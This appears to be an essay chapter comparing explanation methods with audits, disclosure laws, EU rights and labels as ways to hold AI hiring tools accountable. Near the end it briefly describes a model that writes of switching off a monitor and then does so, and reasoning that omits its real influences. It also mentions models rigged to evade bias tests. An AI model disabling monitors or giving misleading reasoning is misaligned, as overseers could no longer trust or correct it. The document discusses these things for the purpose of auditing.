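Even a tool that could read a model's activations perfectly would not show whether companies report their models' failures. An explanation method describes a model, but the candidate, employer, auditor and regulator from the opening example also need to know what people did with it. Institutional mechanisms cover more of that, though they often leave out how the model reached its output:

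| Question | Explanation method | Institutional mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate: why did the employer reject me? | Partly. It can show what raised or lowered her score. | Partly. Records can show the cut-off and what the recruiter did, if she has a right to see them. |
| Employer: does the tool suit our vacancies? | A little. It can reveal that the tool rewards something irrelevant to the job. | Mostly. The developer's instructions and a trial on past vacancies cover much of it. |
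| Auditor: does the hiring process treat candidates alike? | No, but it can help to find the cause of a difference. | Yes, if the auditor can see decisions from every stage. |
| Regulator: are companies reporting failures? | No. | Partly. Reporting duties, inspections and complaints help, but failures that nobody notices stay hidden. |

The candidate gains the most from having both, since an explained score means little to her without the cut-off.

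The two kinds of tool also differ in how easily people can check, manipulate and afford them:

| | Explanation method | Institutional mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check the answer? | Someone who can run the model | Someone with access to the records, such as an auditor or a court |
| How can a company game it? | Choose a flattering method, or build a model that fools the method | Promise little, record little, narrow the audit's scope or hire a lenient auditor |
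| How fast does it go out of date? | As soon as the model changes | A yearly audit can be months behind, but a record of a past decision stays valid |
| What does it cost? | Usually little per decision, once the software is in place | From staff time for a register entry to an estimated $300,000 to $600,000 for the most basic frontier audit |

Explanations depend on records too. When a candidate asks in June about a rejection in January, and the developer has since replaced the model, the employer can explain the decision only if somebody kept the old version or saved an explanation at the time.

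The cost of an audit matters less when many people share it. A $600,000 audit of a model with a million users comes to 60 cents per user, but a small developer with ten customers would have to charge each of them $60,000.

### When the explainer has something to lose

Engineers use explanation methods to find faults in their own models. If a hiring tool gives extra points for a particular font, its engineers want to know. An employer explaining a rejection may prefer to hide such a fault, because the candidate might use the explanation to sue. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) call the engineers' situation cooperative and the employer's adversarial. They argue that methods such as LIME, SHAP and counterfactual explanations can be useful in cooperative situations but are pointless or even harmful in adversarial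 ones.

Their main reason is that the company has many defensible explanations to choose from. It can pick the method, the method's settings and often the group of people it compares the candidate with. Bordt and colleagues used a common type of model trained on German loan applications and found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each applicant. Suppose there are also 100 explanations for a job candidate's rejection, and 90 of them mention her career gap. The employer could send her one of the other ten, which would be true but leave out the gap.

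A company can also influence explanations through its choice of model. On data about diabetes patients, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ considerably even in those cases. On the loan data, fewer than half of the counterfactual explanations that worked for one model also worked for another that had made the same decision. A company could therefore choose the model with the more convenient explanations and truthfully say that it was just as accurate.

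This is harder to catch than the rigged models that Slack and colleagues built. Someone reading those models' code might find the detector that switches the biased model off during testing. But ordinary choices of model and settings leave nothing suspicious to find, and there is no agreed "correct" explanation to compare with the company's.

Repeated dealings also give a developer some reason to be honest. An employer that buys hiring software every year can stop trusting a developer whose explanations turn out to be wrong. A rejected candidate usually gets one explanation from a company she may never deal with again, so the company has less reason to be honest with her.

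#### Testing the system directly

Bordt and colleagues conclude that an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations and test the system herself. She can check whether an explanation is consistent with a decision only if she can send the system applications and see the results. With that access, she can test directly whether the system treats men and women differently.

This argument is convincing for discrimination, since a company is unlikely to choose explanations that expose its own bias. It is less convincing for the candidate, who can't run the tool and wants to know about her own case. A test for gender bias wouldn't reveal that the tool had misread her employment dates.

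The experiments used standard research datasets, so they show how much freedom a company would have but not how often companies abuse it. They covered explanations of single decisions based on tables of personal data, not the reasoning that language models write. Bordt and colleagues expect that models simple enough to understand directly would avoid much of the problem, but they knew of no research that tested them in adversarial situations.

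They also have doubts about institutional mechanisms. A company can shape a system through its choice of training data, features and settings, and even an examiner who can see everything may struggle to prove that any of these choices was wrong. Reviewing a system built by a large team would also take a lot of staff time. Required documentation could therefore look objective without being much use.

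### Explanations as a substitute for disclosure

Some legal scholars worry that explanations also help companies keep secrets. In their view, transparency originally meant letting people see something for themselves, such as the minutes of a meeting or the data behind a decision. In debates about AI, it increasingly means that the company describes what it did. If lawmakers accept the description as transparency, the company no longer has to let outsiders inspect the model, and its secrecy starts to look legitimate.

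Public institutions have acted similarly. When the European Central Bank came under pressure to be more open, it resisted releasing raw records and argued in its annual reports that transparency also meant structuring information so that the public could understand it. This is a reasonable aim, but it left the bank in control of what people learned.

Secrecy can also keep officials from understanding their own systems. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials told families who challenged the algorithm that they could not access the information it had used. The Netherlands Court of Auditors found that ministries with outsourced algorithms knew little about their quality and referred questions to the supplier.

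Most people couldn't make sense of a complex model's code, but journalists, researchers and lawyers could examine it for them. Companies often cite the public's lack of understanding as a reason not to disclose, and also argue that disclosure would help people cheat. The risk of cheating depends on what the system measures. A borrower who raises her credit score by paying off her debts has become a safer borrower, and nobody can change their past record. But a fraud detector that relies on water use is easy to fool, because someone making a false claim can leave a tap running.

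Lawmakers can require disclosure instead of explanation. In 2019 Idaho passed a law on the tools that help judges decide whom to jail before trial. O'Shaughnessy describes how it opened all the documents and data used to build these tools to public inspection, and stopped developers from withholding them as trade secrets. Defence lawyers and watchdogs were supposed to find the problems, but the law doesn't ensure that anyone has the time or money to look. The original bill would also have banned tools that were not "free from bias", but lawmakers dropped this after witnesses asked who would assess the tools and pay for the work.

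The scholars criticized a draft of the AI Act, and the final version addresses part of their criticism. People can now complain to a market surveillance authority, and some will have a right to an explanation. But the public still mostly has to rely on what developers write about their own systems. The secrecy argument is strongest when a company offers an explanation instead of access. It is no reason to refuse an explanation when an auditor or a court can also examine the system being explained.

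### Why institutions still need explanations

Defenders of explanation methods reply that an institution without technical evidence can end up certifying only paperwork. An auditor might confirm that an employer has a fairness policy, a person in charge of it and a completed impact assessment without learning how the hiring tool scores applicants. For example, one impact assessment of Avola, the Dutch welfare software, gave no figure for the software's errors.

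People affected by a decision also have a claim to the reasons for it in their own case. A process can be fair on average and still make a mistake about one person, and an audit of 10,000 applications would probably not reveal it. The claim is especially strong against a government, because a welfare applicant has no other provider to apply to.

The United States has required lenders to give such reasons for decades. O'Shaughnessy writes that legislators, regulators and courts have described two aims: to help people correct errors or improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination. A lender that has to state its reasons may avoid ones it would be ashamed of. An officer at one lender said the rules make developers ask whether they are comfortable "telling the world that this is what you're relying on". Other analysts say the notices are rarely clear or useful enough to help consumers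 much.

The credit rules also suggest a partial answer to cherry-picking. One method they give as acceptable is to list the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants. If regulators made one such method compulsory, with a fixed comparison group, a company could no longer search through 100 explanations for the most favorable one. It could still choose its model with the explanations in mind, however, and the American rules allow various methods rather than requiring one.

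### The legal right to an explanation

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions that seriously affect them. Lawyers argued for years about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. The law's clearest mention of an explanation is in a recital, an introductory passage that helps courts interpret a law but is not binding.

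The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet did not adequately explain the assessment, and an Austrian court asked the EU's highest court what information the company had to provide.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the February ruling, says the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied". The customer must be able to understand which of their personal data the company used, and how. It could be appropriate to tell the customer how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it.

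The words "actually applied" could be a problem for a company that explains its model using an approximation of it. But the Court's suggestion about different data closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, and Bordt and colleagues showed that a company may have many of those to choose from.

The ruling handles secrecy better. A company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Countries can't pass laws that always deny access when a trade secret is at stake.

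#### From credit scores to hiring scores

A company might try to avoid these duties by saying that its software only produces a score and somebody else makes the decision. The same court had largely closed this loophole for credit scoring in 2023, in a case about the German company SCHUFA. The law firm Arthur Cox's *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a credit score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter a contract with someone.

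By the same reasoning, a hiring score could count as a decision if the employer rejects everyone below 60 points. This would be much harder to argue if a recruiter read five applications with similar scores and chose between them.

The AI Act's right to an explanation is meant to cover more of these cases, because it applies even when a high-risk system only helps a person decide. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't provide the same right, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the amended Act leaves the GDPR in force.

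Until the high-risk rules apply to hiring tools in December 2027, a candidate probably has no strong claim to an explanation under either law if the recruiter gave the score little weight.

Much of the institutional support is also missing. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the technical standards for high-risk systems had been published, on developers' quality management. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* adds that several countries had not yet appointed authorities to supervise certain AI systems. Data protection authorities already exist, so for now the GDPR is the more practical route for a candidate who thinks an explanation is wrong.

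### What explanations and labels do to people's judgement

An explanation should help people follow a system when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this by having people judge the tone of product reviews and answer law school admission questions with help from an AI system. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations didn't improve their results. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendations, whether or not those recommendations were correct.

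For example, suppose a tool makes 100 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 80 are right. Without explanations, a recruiter follows 70 of the right ones and 10 of the wrong ones. She overrules the other 10 wrong ones, so she makes 80 good decisions. With explanations, she follows 76 of the right ones and 16 of the wrong ones, and overrules the other four wrong ones. She now follows the tool 92 times instead of 80, but still makes 80 good decisions.

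Seeing how a model works can also distract people. In another set of experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate apartment prices with help from a model. Those who saw the workings of a simple version were better at predicting its estimates. But people who could see a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

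Explanations seem to work better when they make an answer easy to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported in 2023 that people solving difficult mazes relied less on wrong AI answers when they received explanations that made checking easier. Anyone can follow a line through a maze and see whether it hits a wall, but a recruiter who reads that an answer about teamwork lowered a candidate's score by ten points can't quickly tell whether it should have.

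#### Certification labels

A label is meant to condense an assessment into something people can take in at a glance. Scharowski and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people and found that certification labels increased their trust in AI systems and their willingness to use them. But *Bridging the Communication Gap* (Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues, 2025) cites a study by Wischnewski and colleagues that found no evidence that labels increased trust. One possible reason for the mixed results is that labels matter most for systems people find moderately trustworthy and do little for those they already strongly trust or distrust.

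Fischer and colleagues interviewed 16 people, mostly software and AI practitioners, about labels modelled on the EU's energy labels for appliances. The labels rated two image-recognition models on accuracy, robustness, speed and energy use. Many participants liked how quickly they could compare the models, and one said it felt like shopping for a washing machine.

But the labels were easy to misread. One participant thought "robustness" meant that a model rarely made things up, when it referred to how well the model performed on deliberately altered images. Others couldn't tell how the ratings combined into an overall score. Participants generally wanted an official, independent body to issue the labels but struggled to name one. Nearly half worried that such a body might be biased, and one worried about bribery.

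The researchers recruited participants partly through their own networks, and five participants had previously worked with a member of the research team. The labels also described technical performance and did not certify that anyone had checked a system for discrimination or a company for honesty, so the interviews provide little evidence of how people would respond to audit results.

Higher trust is a good result only if the labelled systems deserve it. The surveys and interviews on labels did not test whether people could tell good systems from bad ones.

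None of these studies compared explanations directly with institutional mechanisms. To do so, researchers could give recruiters several hiring tools, some of them secretly biased. They would randomly provide an explanation, an audit result, both or neither, and count how often the recruiters rejected the biased tools. The evidence so far gives reason to doubt that explanations alone protect people, but less reason to believe that audits or labels protect them better.

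### Explanations as evidence in an audit

Explanation methods become more useful when somebody with no interest in the result runs them. Bordt and colleagues accept that an examiner's tests may resemble some explanation methods. What matters to them is that the examiner designs and carries out the tests. For the hiring tool, an audit could go like this:

1. The auditor compares how many men and women the employer rejects at each stage, and finds that the tool rejects more women.
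2. She uses an attribution method to look for possible causes, having fixed the method and comparison group before seeing any results. It suggests that career gaps lower people's scores.
3. She removes the gaps from copies of real applications and runs them through the tool again, and most of the difference disappears.
4. The developer changes the tool, and she repeats the first comparison to see whether the change worked.

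The auditor can use the attribution as a lead, but the decision to hold the developer responsible doesn't depend on it. If the method had identified the wrong feature, the third step would probably have revealed the mistake.

Regulators have found practical reasons to divide the work in a similar way. When Colorado began writing rules against unfair discrimination by insurers' algorithms, its insurance regulator had a small staff and hundreds of companies to supervise. O'Shaughnessy thought the regulator was unlikely to have the resources to judge technical explanations. Early discussions instead focused on testing outcomes, using names and addresses to estimate customers' race where insurers had not recorded it. Insurers could then use explanation methods to learn why their models failed the tests.

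Under the US Federal Reserve's guidance on model risk, which O'Shaughnessy described in 2023, independent teams inside a bank should be able to challenge its models and force changes. The guidance recommends using several statistical tests because any single one is rarely enough, and O'Shaughnessy argues that explanation methods could be among them. This approach may work better in banking than elsewhere because banks lose money when their models are wrong, whereas an employer may lose nothing when its hiring tool rejects a good candidate.

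An auditor can use a language model's written reasoning in much the same way, as METR did when companies gave it access to their internal models' full reasoning. If a model writes that it plans to switch off a monitor and then does so, that is strong evidence of a problem. Reasoning that looks innocent is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong, because models often leave out what influenced them.

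How far an auditor can trust a model's written reasoning depends partly on how the company trained the model. For example, the training error that Anthropic disclosed in August may have taught its models to write reasoning that merely looks good. An auditor could read thousands of pages of that reasoning without learning of the error, so she would also need the company's training records to judge how far to trust it.
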